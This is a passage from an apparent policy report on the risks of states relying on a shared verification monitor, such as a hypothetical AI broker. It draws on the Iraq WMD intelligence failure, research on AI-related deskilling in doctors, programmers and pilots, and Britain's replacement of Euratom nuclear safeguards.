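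| 1997 | UN inspectors | No firm evidence of a restart | Parts of the programme still hidden; production likely to wait until sanctions or inspections eased |
| December 2000 | Satellites, intercepts, defectors, foreign services | No major steps towards a restart | One source suggests production; not confirmed |
| October 2002 | The same, plus intercepted aluminium tubes | Programme restarted (moderate confidence) | Iraq "has" the weapons (high confidence) |

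The agencies grew more certain during the years when they had the least reliable information. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, former senior intelligence officers who reviewed the failure for the CIA, found in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (2005) that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998. The later information was mostly indirect, such as images of suspect buildings and reports that Iraq was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses.

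The analysts filled the gap by assuming that Iraq, which had made these weapons before and lied about them, was probably still doing both. The Robb-Silberman commission thought this a reasonable hypothesis, but found that it had gradually become a presumption, until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. They could then treat almost anything as evidence that it did. One CIA memorandum about mobile weapons laboratories argued that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM" indicated that the laboratories were well hidden.

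The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories came mostly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who was talking to a foreign intelligence service. The American Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service refused to let American officers question him, and the Defense Department's human intelligence service did not try to check whether he was reliable because it believed that was the analysts' job. His account was the main basis for the shift from saying Iraq could have biological weapons to saying it had them. The CIA formally withdrew his reports as fabricated in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

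Curveball's reports on biological weapons also affected judgements about chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think that Iraq had no large chemical programme. The reports moved them away from that view, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

Policymakers saw little of this uncertainty. The estimate stated that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, but only on page 13, after stating twice that the programme had restarted. Kay said in his interview that reports tended to lose their caveats as they moved up through the government.

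### How much the reliance explains

Reliance on the inspectors was one cause among several. Iraq was also extremely hard to spy on. The United States had no embassy there, and Kerr and colleagues described how the Iraqis isolated their weapons scientists from outsiders. According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy his stocks. The recruitment drive after September 2001 failed even though the CIA no longer had inspectors in Iraq to rely on, which suggests that the regime's secrecy would have defeated many earlier attempts too. Still, a drive begun in 1991 would have had over a decade to succeed instead of eighteen months.

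The military also had priority in using much of the equipment. American pilots were patrolling no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq, and Kerr and colleagues found that monitoring the air defences in the south diverted technical collection from other important targets. They added that the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran were higher priorities than Iraq's until late 2002, and that budget cuts after the Cold War had weakened collection and analysis everywhere.

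When Senate investigators asked why there had been no aggressive plan for human sources before 2000, collection managers blamed their budgets. The gap probably came from a combination of tight budgets and reliance on the inspectors, since an agency that has to make cuts will cut the work it expects to miss least, and UNSCOM was already covering Iraqi weapons in the mid-1990s. But more money might not have solved the problem. PBS (2004) reported the Senate committee's view that many of the failings came from poor management and a "broken corporate culture," which extra funds and staff would not fix.

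Poor analysis is the hardest of these causes to trace to the inspectors. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Yet the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The US Army's centre for foreign ground weapons advised that the tubes were poor choices for rockets, but its analysts did not know the manufacturing tolerances of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian rocket it was based on or comparable American ones. They could have found these out without a spy in Baghdad. The Robb-Silberman commission's *Overview of the Report* attributed the whole failure in large part to analytical shortcomings.

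Comparisons with other years and other intelligence services are also reasons not to put too much blame on reliance on UNSCOM. In 1990 the United States had broad collection and no UNSCOM to rely on, and it badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programs. In 2002, when it overestimated them, other governments made the same mistake. Kay told the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Efforts to Determine the Status of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004) that President Chirac of France had referred to Iraq's possession of such weapons, and that German intelligence had also believed Iraq had them. France and Germany may also have come to depend on UNSCOM, but Kay's testimony does not establish whether they did.

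The evidence suggests that reliance on the inspectors, along with the demands of the no-fly zones, explains much of why American collection on the weapons programmes was so thin when the inspectors left. Reliance also explains some of the slow start afterwards, since there was little to build on. It probably explains less of the failure to get a spy inside, and very little of the bad reasoning about the tubes.

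The shortage of intelligence did make bad reasoning more dangerous. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign intelligence service that handled Curveball warned a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal," because he assumed that other sources supported the claim about biological weapons. With more intelligence available, that assumption might have been correct.

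### When the inspectors came back

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its head, Hans Blix, said it carried out 700 inspections at 500 sites in three months. *Panel* (Linzer 2005), a *Washington Post* report on the Robb-Silberman findings, said that by the time of the invasion the inspectors had tested and disproved every piece of new American evidence.

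Access to sites let the inspectors test Curveball's story in a way that satellite images could not. He had described mobile laboratories driving in and out of a particular site, but satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across their path. American analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. On February 9, 2003, less than six weeks before the invasion, UNMOVIC inspectors went to the site and found that the wall was permanent.

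The IAEA had similar results on the nuclear side. It found that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged, and it concluded that the aluminium tubes were for rockets. About two weeks before the war, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme (Paul Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004).

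American analysts gave these findings little weight. The October estimate had named the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute, near Baghdad, as a place where Iraq could be making biological agents. After inspectors returned to Iraq, they visited the institute and found no evidence of such work, but the Senate committee reported that analysts discounted the result.

This attitude went back to the 1990s. Laipson recalled that UNSCOM had begun to doubt whether Iraq still had large stocks, while the American agencies assumed that a UN body could not be as tough-minded as they were. The agencies did not trust the inspectors' judgement, yet they depended on them for facts and had collected almost no new intelligence of their own to support a different conclusion.

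The CIA's defence, given in a speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute, was that the agencies could have concluded before the war that Saddam had destroyed his weapons only by ignoring what the UN itself said it could not verify. The inspectors had never accounted for all of Iraq's old stocks. They also missed prohibited activity in 2002 and 2003; Kay told the senators that his team had found hundreds of cases that Iraq should have declared. But a gap in the accounts is weak evidence that a weapon exists, and the agencies' estimate of up to 500 tons of chemical weapons rested largely on such gaps and on what Iraq could produce.

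Thin intelligence was also not to blame for the war itself. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official, argued in AFCEA's *Iraq War Intelligence Failures Led to Current Limitations* that "the estimate did not cause the war," and that the people who decided on the war had not read it. Vice President Cheney had declared in August 2002, before the estimate was written, that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The belief also predated the Bush administration. Kenneth Pollack, who worked on President Clinton's National Security Council staff, recalled in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the intelligence agencies had convinced him and his colleagues that Iraq had rebuilt its programmes after the inspectors left, though the written nuclear assessments of those years were more cautious.

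Even with those limits, the episode shows how a state that cannot check for itself may reject a reliable monitor, a danger that the lock-in model leaves out. The UN inspectors in Iraq were close to the truth, but the American government was confident enough to dismiss them. The decline of its own intelligence collection had left its agencies with false confidence as well as poor information. A state in the same position could treat a broker's clean report on its rival as proof that the rival was hiding things well.

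The American government had people who could tell that the international inspectors were right about the tubes. Its main group of nuclear specialists, in the Department of Energy, judged that the tubes were better suited to rockets than to centrifuges, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Both had read the same reports as the CIA, but in 2002 most of the other agencies sided with the CIA. The Energy Department still accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, so only the State Department's bureau rejected that conclusion. A small audit team could similarly check an AI broker's claims for a state that relied on one, but this would help only if ministers listened to the team.

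## What happens to professionals' skills when they work with AI

The Energy Department's specialists could judge the tubes because they knew how centrifuges work. A state that had relied on an AI broker for ten years might still employ people like that but find that they could no longer do the job without the broker. Researchers have started to test for this loss of skill among doctors and programmers who work with AI, and they have studied it for much longer in airline pilots. None of the studies described here tested intelligence analysts, so applying their results to a verification service takes some guesswork.

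A service can run short of skill because experienced analysts get rusty or because recruits who have had the broker's reports since their first day never learn the work. Rusty analysts mostly need practice, but the recruits need teachers, and the people who could have taught them may have retired by then.

A failure to learn is also harder for a government to notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the systems now tracking AI use mostly record people using skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether newcomers are learning, but only in small groups. The paper concludes that nobody can tell whether AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

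### Doctors in Poland and Norway

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians. That Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined the work of 19 doctors at four clinics. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are inspections of the large bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen.

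After the AI tool arrived, it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. Their main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

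That share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If the tool caused the drop, doctors with decades of experience lost about a fifth of their detection rate within a few months.

But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed that winter. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. This freed the clinics to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have looked less carefully for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study had no record of how long they spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the clinics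 that had the highest rates beforehand, which can happen when an unusually good spell ends.

Another of the study's figures makes a change in the patients more plausible. In the three months after the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, below their earlier rate of 28.4% without it. The difference is small enough to be chance. But in 20 randomised trials that the study cites, similar tools raised detection by about 8 points, so one would expect a rate well above 28.4% if nothing else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors who are used to the tool do worse than normal when it is off.

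A Norwegian trial was closer to the situation of a state leaving a broker, because the doctors lost the tool altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had the tool, while they used it and after they lost it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

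| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool, but after adjusting for differences between the patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no measurable change in either group's performance between the start and the end. They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once the tool is withdrawn.

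This is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool also hadn't improved those doctors' results while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI held steady and the doctors who were already good at it improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years whether or not they use AI.

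The colonoscopy studies give only weak support to the idea that AI quickly ruins experts' skills. At worst, experienced endoscopists seem to have lost part of their skill while they were still using the tool, and they may have regained it once the tool was gone. If analysts were similar, a state that left a broker after a year or two would find its experienced staff not much less skilled than before.

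### Programmers and puzzle solvers

There is stronger experimental evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well programmers learned an unfamiliar code library with and without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiment, the 52 participants were mostly junior and had all used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

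The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that worked by hand. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Scores differed most on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors in code. A small team checking an AI broker for its government would need a similar ability to notice when plausible work is wrong and explain why.

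The average hides large differences between people who used the assistant in different ways. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six styles of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
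| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those with no AI. These groups are tiny, though, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month or whether the weaker group would have caught up with more practice.

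Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 American graduates on logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. They solved some puzzles alone, spent 20 minutes on more puzzles, then worked alone again. In the middle stage, two of the three groups could see where one object belonged in exchange for a deduction of a fraction of a point. By the end, the group without access to help had sped up by 1.95 correct placements a minute, the group with the larger deduction by 1.66, and the group with the smaller deduction by 1.32. This pattern would fit with help getting in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak because the largest difference passed only a lenient statistical test and all three groups ended up equally accurate. The evidence may be weak partly because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

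How long people worked alone before asking for help better predicted what they learned. Participants who did more of the thinking themselves improved more, while the number of times they asked made no difference once Wu and colleagues accounted for effort and starting ability. Participants again chose how long to work alone, so this doesn't prove that effort caused the improvement. But it agrees with the programming experiment, where people who used the assistant to understand the work learned more than those who used it to avoid the work.

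Wu and colleagues also found that people's speed with AI overstated how well they would later do without it. A ministry could similarly overestimate its analysts' own abilities if it judged them on reports they wrote with the broker's findings in front of them.

### Evidence that AI can teach

Other studies found no harm, or some benefit. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who learned to program with an AI code generator did as well without the generator as those who had learned by hand. A week later they scored slightly higher than the other group, though the difference could be due to chance. Unlike the participants in Anthropic's experiment, they spent part of their training modifying code by hand, which may be why they kept up.

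*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with an AI tool did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The comparison included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference.

The same tool may help some people learn and let others avoid learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice associated with AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users linked to two elite competitions. For recent entrants who reached one of those competitions, the university contest ICPC, a bigger shift towards the pattern went with better performance without AI. The study's explanation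 is that people need skills of their own to qualify for such contests, so those who let AI replace their practice don't get in. An intelligence service could tell the two kinds of user apart in the same way, by testing recruits and trainees without AI.

### What airline pilots forgot

Aviation has had this problem for decades. Computers do most of the flying on a modern airliner, but the pilots must be able to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various systems switched off. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience.

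The pilots could still handle the aircraft. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows which way to steer turned off, yet with both off they made few serious errors of course or altitude. They did worse at navigation. When they had to find their way by radio beacon instead of by flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Seven were wrong about where to abandon the landing. Nearly all of them could still work the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

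Casner and colleagues also introduced faults after disabling the warnings that would normally report them. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 drifted off their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised this kind of problem in training did no better. The researchers suspected that the training covered only a few familiar failures.

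The experiment can't show how far these pilots' skills had fallen, because nobody tested them before they spent years with automation. But its results match those of an older study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, done in 1971 or earlier, which trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. Those pilots' control of the aircraft held up, but their memory for procedures and their mental picture of the flight had declined badly.

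Attention may explain some of the difference between pilots. During the flights, an experimenter asked them every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered most from the flight made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out a faulty airspeed reading. Casner and colleagues thought that pilots could keep their mental skills by closely following what the computer was doing, but questioned how well anyone can concentrate on a system that hardly ever fails. Officials who read a reliable broker's reports year after year would have the same difficulty.

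Regulators have responded by requiring a small amount of manual practice and recommending more. *Pilots*, in the online code of American federal regulations (eCFR), requires airline pilots to practise several manual exercises in a simulator every 24 months, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall. *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. It advises against fixed monthly quotas unless scientific evidence supports them. It also recommends surprise exercises, because well-known drills may not measure a pilot's real skill.

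European guidance is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, supports manual practice but wants airlines to assess carefully when it is safe with passengers aboard. It reports that some European airlines currently require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain height.

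### From the cockpit to the intelligence service

The skills that faded in pilots are similar to those analysts use. An analyst who works out that a data centre draws too much power for its declared chips, then looks for a second source to confirm it, is doing something more like diagnosing a faulty altimeter than steering. A verification service should therefore expect its analysts' skills to decline sooner than its technicians' skill at handling equipment.

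The effect on analysts could also be larger than on the doctors. The colonoscopy tool only drew attention to spots on a screen, and the doctor still moved the camera and decided what to do. Wu and colleagues cite a chess experiment by Poulidis and others in which the effect of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or just directed their attention. A broker that delivered finished verdicts would leave analysts with much less to do than one that pointed to suspicious evidence and let them judge. Analysts also learn slowly from experience because they may not find out for years, if ever, that they misjudged a building, whereas a doctor soon gets a laboratory report on a growth.

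Staff turnover would turn weak learning into a loss for the whole service. In the invented example used earlier, a government stopped replacing the 15% of its staff who left each year. If it replaced them all instead, every post would be full after eight years, but only 27% of the staff would ever have worked without the broker, assuming that old and new employees leave at the same rate. If recruits learned as little as the programmers who handed over all their coding, the service would have lost most of its independent judgement. A budget comparison would miss this loss because it counts only posts.

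A service could use the broker to train people instead. Analysts could write down their own judgement of a site before opening the broker's report, then study any differences. This would preserve the independent effort that went with learning in the puzzle experiment, and it would give them quicker feedback than they usually get. But the broker's reports would serve as the answer key, so if they were biased, the analysts would gradually learn the same bias. Some of the exercises would therefore have to use cases that other evidence had settled. Those cases would also have to be unfamiliar to the analysts, which rules out well-known ones such as the Iraqi aluminium tubes.

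Practice of this kind protects only people's skills, and an analyst whose government leaves a broker may have very little to analyse. Informants take years to recruit, and the CIA still had none inside Iraq's weapons programmes more than four years after the UN inspectors left. Satellites and sensors take money and time to replace. Archives can be the hardest to restore. Analysts often judge a building by comparing it with earlier pictures, and if a government stopped photographing a site when it joined the broker, and no commercial satellite happened to cover it, the government cannot get pictures from those years later.

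## Britain's departure from the Euratom inspectorate

Britain had little trouble with records when it left Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had inspected its civil nuclear sites since the 1970s. The sites kept their own accounts of the uranium and plutonium they held, so a new British inspectorate could ask them for an opening record. *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), an impact assessment by BEIS, then the business and energy department, estimated that this would cost the whole industry about £20,000.

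Hiring inspectors and getting other governments to accept the new arrangements took much longer. Britain is the only state that has left a shared nuclear monitor and published what leaving cost, so its experience is the closest thing to a measurement of the exit cost *X* in the lock-in model.

### What the inspectors did

Britain joined Euratom in 1973. According to *Brexit*, a House of Lords committee report on energy security, Euratom's inspectors made some 220 inspections in Britain in 2014. The inspections covered more than 100 facilities and took 1,000 person-days. Operators reported what nuclear material they held and moved, and the inspectors checked these reports against the material on site.

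The IAEA also inspected in Britain, but less intensively. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, including Britain, to accept safeguards, but Britain accepts them voluntarily on its civil material. Euratom worked jointly with the IAEA, and BEIS described Euratom's inspections and reporting requirements as more frequent and more demanding than the IAEA's.

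Britain left Euratom because it was leaving the European Union, not because of the quality of the inspections. BEIS argued that the two organisations were "uniquely legally joined", since no country outside the EU had ever been a full member of Euratom. The Lords committee pointed out that they were distinct in law. In *The Nuclear Safeguards Bill may not protect the UK's nuclear industry*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Smith noted that membership also crossed two of the government's red lines, because it brought the jurisdiction of the European Court of Justice and free movement for nuclear specialists.

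### Building a replacement

The government gave notice on March 29, 2017 that Britain would leave Euratom, with departure due two years later. That year it asked the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security, to set up a national safeguards system. ONR staff later wrote in *Building A New State System Of Accountancy* (Dicks, Beaman and colleagues, 2020) that they had started "from a limited base". Mina Golshan, ONR's deputy chief inspector, told the Lords committee that ONR had 10 safeguards staff and needed 12 more just to handle the required reporting. Such a small team is to be expected after decades of relying on Euratom, but it doesn't prove that Britain once had a larger service that declined.

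ONR needed legal powers before it could act. The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018* became law on June 26, 2018 and let ministers write the detailed regulations. Britain also had to replace its agreements with the IAEA, because Euratom had been a party to them. It signed two new ones on June 7, 2018, covering inspections and the extra information Britain volunteers.

Nuclear trade required a further set of agreements. Under American law, an exporter can't send nuclear material or share nuclear information without a cooperation agreement between the two governments. Euratom had nine such agreements with outside countries, and Britain gave priority to signing its own with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. It signed the American one first, in 2018.

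Recruitment worried ONR most. It told the Lords committee that training an inspector took 12 to 24 months, depending on experience. Smith said that 20 more inspectors were needed and that each would take five years to train, which would have meant no new inspectors before 2022. ONR's estimate proved closer. DWP's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2020), a letter from the minister responsible for ONR, reported that ONR had 14 safeguards inspectors in post by March 2019 and 22 specialists, including accountants, by October 2020, all of whom had finished their training. Smith's five years may describe an inspector with more experience than the new regime needed.

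The accountants also needed software to take in the operators' reports and convert them for the IAEA. ONR had that working by March 2019. Euratom had already installed some of the physical equipment. Under the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020), Britain took ownership of that equipment and paid the EU its book value. Power Technology listed five sites with this equipment, including Sellafield and Dounreay.

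### What it cost, and what a gap would have cost

BEIS put ONR's transition costs at about £28m from April 2017 to December 2020. Most of the early spending went on recruitment, training and the IT system. ONR estimated it might need a team of 30 to 35.

Running the new system would cost £8.6m to £10.5m a year, while Britain had been contributing £3.3m to £4.9m a year to Euratom's safeguards budget. Most of the increase came from losing a subsidy from other members. BEIS estimated that Euratom spent about £8.1m a year on inspecting Britain, and other members had been paying roughly half of that. On the central estimates, Britain would pay £5.5m a year more than before, with £4.1m replacing the subsidy and £1.4m due to ONR being more expensive than Euratom.

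After discounting and including some smaller items, BEIS estimated £84m in costs and £21m in saved contributions, a net cost of £63m over ten years. The first four years were for setting up the system, so the figure includes only about six years of running it. In its consultation a few months earlier, the UK government had expected a net cost of £29m to £35m. BEIS explained that it had left out part of the spending during the transition and had wrongly expected a new accounting requirement to save ONR money.

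Even the higher figure is small for a government. It comes to about £6m a year, less than 0.2% of the £3.5bn that Britain's civil nuclear energy sector added to the economy in 2014.

Having no system would have been far more expensive. Countries that sell nuclear material need assurance that the buyer won't divert it to weapons, and BEIS concluded that without safeguards Britain probably couldn't trade in nuclear material, equipment or technology. The parts of the industry that relied on this trade, including the existing power stations, new construction and fuel supply, "would no longer be able to operate". The power stations, which supplied about a fifth of Britain's electricity, could have run until they used up the fuel in their reactors and any stockpiles. Britain would then have burned more coal and gas.

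BEIS didn't put a price on this. For example, if a long gap in inspections had caused a stoppage that cost the sector a tenth of one year's output, the loss would have been £350m, more than five times the net cost of the new system over ten years.

### What the transition period bought

ONR told the Lords committee that copying all of Euratom's system by March 2019 was "unlikely to be achievable". It aimed to meet the IAEA's requirements by then and to reach Euratom's standard later. The committee wanted the government to arrange a transition so that the industry would not face a "cliff-edge".

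Britain and the EU agreed on a transition period. Britain's departure was delayed until January 31, 2020, and for the next eleven months the country was outside Euratom but still under its rules and still receiving its inspectors. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over inspections at 11pm on December 31, 2020, 21 months after the original deadline and 45 months after Britain gave notice.

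The transition saved ONR almost no money, since it had to hire and train the same people either way, but it let ONR build the new system while the old one was still running. BEIS suggested that trainees could shadow Euratom's inspectors. For over a year, ONR's accountants processed reports from British operators alongside Euratom, which let them test the new software before anything depended on it.

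Britain might have avoided a stoppage even without the extra time provided by the transition. The minister maintained in the letter that ONR had been ready to meet its international obligations by March 2019, about two years after it began preparing. But that claim covers only the regulator, and exporters also needed the new trade agreements to be in force. Because of the transition, Britain never tested whether a system built in two years would have been enough.

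The lock-in model can estimate how much a transition might reduce the exit cost. If a state rebuilds at a steady pace and the monitor keeps serving it for a fraction *f* of the rebuilding time, the exit cost falls to (1 − *f*)² of what it would have been. The 1 − *f* is squared because the state begins its independence with less capacity missing and needs less time to finish rebuilding. In the invented example, the state took five years to rebuild and faced an exit cost of 18 units. A two-year transition would cut that to about 6.5. A five-year transition would remove it, leaving only the bill for salaries and equipment, and Britain was close to this case.

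A transition is worth less to a state that is leaving because the monitor treats it badly, since the bad treatment continues during the transition. If a broker's bias does the state 8 units of harm a year and its service is worth 3, staying two more years means a net loss of 10 units, which cancels most of what the transition saves. Britain had no complaint against Euratom, so it lost very little by waiting.

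The transition also depended on the EU's cooperation. Section 4 of the 2018 Act required ministers to ask the European Council to extend the Euratom arrangements if, 28 days before departure, Britain had neither signed its main replacement agreements nor secured other cover, but the Council could refuse. Britain was in this position because its own safeguards team had about ten people when it announced its departure.

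The EU had good reasons to grant it. European companies had rights to nuclear material on British soil, and British sites stored and reprocessed spent fuel for other countries. A lapse in British safeguards would have been a problem for the EU too. The withdrawal agreement required Britain to match the effectiveness and coverage of Euratom's system, which the British government had already promised to do.

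### How the new system has worked

ONR (2022) reported that it met all of Britain's safeguards obligations in its first year and facilitated every inspection the IAEA had planned, despite the pandemic. Its professional lead for safeguards credited the maturity of Britain's 70-year-old nuclear industry and ONR's practice of combining safeguards work with safety and security where it could.

The running cost also matched the forecast, though other forecasts were less accurate. BEIS's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations 2021* (2021) put it at about £9.5m a year. The government paid for the first fifteen months. From April 2022, nuclear operators paid most of the cost and the government paid about £1.4m a year.

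| | Expected in 2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's safeguards staff | 30 to 35 | 26 in the first year |
| ONR's running cost | £8.6m to £10.5m a year | About £9.5m a year (2021 figure) |
| Inspections | Same level as under Euratom, which made some 220 in 2014 | 20 in 2025 |
| Operators' costs | £0.5m to £0.8m to set up, for the whole industry, plus up to £0.1m a year | £0.4m to £0.9m over two and a half years for most operators that gave a figure |

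ONR visits sites about a tenth as often as Euratom did, though the two may count inspections differently. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* records 20 on-site inspections by ONR, and another 31 by the IAEA at the four facilities the IAEA had selected. ONR found 18 of the 20 inspected operations satisfactory and asked for improvements at the other two. It does much of its checking from a desk, and in 2025 it reviewed more than a thousand accounting reports containing about 500,000 lines of data. Because ONR makes fewer visits, the published cost may be for a somewhat different service from the one Euratom provided.

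Outsiders can't easily tell whether that service is as good as Euratom's. The energy department (DESNZ)'s *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) concluded that the new rules had been "broadly successful". Its best evidence was that the IAEA could still reach its conclusions about Britain each year. DESNZ also sent a questionnaire to ONR and the main operators. Of those who replied, 55% thought the rules moderately successful at matching Euratom and 33% thought them very successful. All the review's percentages would fit a total of nine replies, one of them presumably from ONR, which was being asked about its own work.

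Operators complained mainly about the accountancy and control plans that Britain had added to Euratom's requirements. They said the plans took up too much staff time and that ONR's approach to them was inconsistent. DESNZ quoted an earlier review of ONR as a whole, in which the regulator recognised that its newer inspectors sometimes treated guidance as a checklist when they should have applied principles to each site. Filling posts on time evidently does not ensure that inspectors have enough judgement. DESNZ also warned that some of the costs operators reported might include ONR's fees, so the overrun may be smaller than it looks.

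Britain has taken much longer to replace Euratom's methods than its inspectors. Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), the record of a Lords debate that June, shows that British operators were still describing their facilities on Euratom-style forms more than five years after the handover. The 2019 rules had also given operators 30 days to report changes to a facility's design, the same period Britain had to tell the IAEA. An operator could therefore report on the last day and leave ONR no time to check anything.

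According to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026), regulations that took effect in July 2026 replace the forms with the IAEA's. They also give operators 23 days to report design changes and ONR the remaining seven, and correct an oversight that had left one kind of non-compliance without a penalty. DESNZ's *Nuclear Safeguards* (2026) allows three years to change the forms, so the work should finish in 2029, twelve years after Britain gave notice. None of these leftover problems stopped trade or put Britain in breach of its obligations. Copying Euratom's methods was an easy way to start, and Britain could fix the problems later.

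### How far the case applies to an AI broker

Britain's experience shows that a state can replace a shared monitor even after relying on it for decades. Britain had relied on Euratom for 47 years and started with a handful of staff, but it had a working replacement in less than four years, at a transition cost of about £28m. If every exit were like this one, a threat to leave would be credible.

But Euratom inspected Britain to reassure other countries, whereas a state would rely on an AI broker mainly to watch its rivals. Everything ONR needed to inspect was on British territory, and British law could compel operators to admit its inspectors. A state that left a broker could hire more inspectors, but they would have no right to enter data centres abroad, so its position would be closer to that of the CIA after UN inspectors left Iraq than to Britain's.

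Britain also had a second monitor, the IAEA, which continued to inspect there and publish its conclusions, so other countries did not have to rely on the British government's word about British plutonium. If a state left the only body that checked compliance with an AI agreement, its rivals would have only its own assurances about its data centres. They might respond by relaxing their own compliance, which would make leaving more harmful to the state that left. A second independent monitor would make leaving easier, as the IAEA did for Britain.

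A hostile counterpart could have made even Britain's exit much harder by refusing a transition, removing the monitoring equipment, barring trainees from shadowing its inspectors and pressing other countries to delay their trade agreements. ONR would then have had two years to prepare, with no live system to practise alongside. It says it could have managed the minimum in that time, but any slip would have put the power stations' fuel supply at risk.

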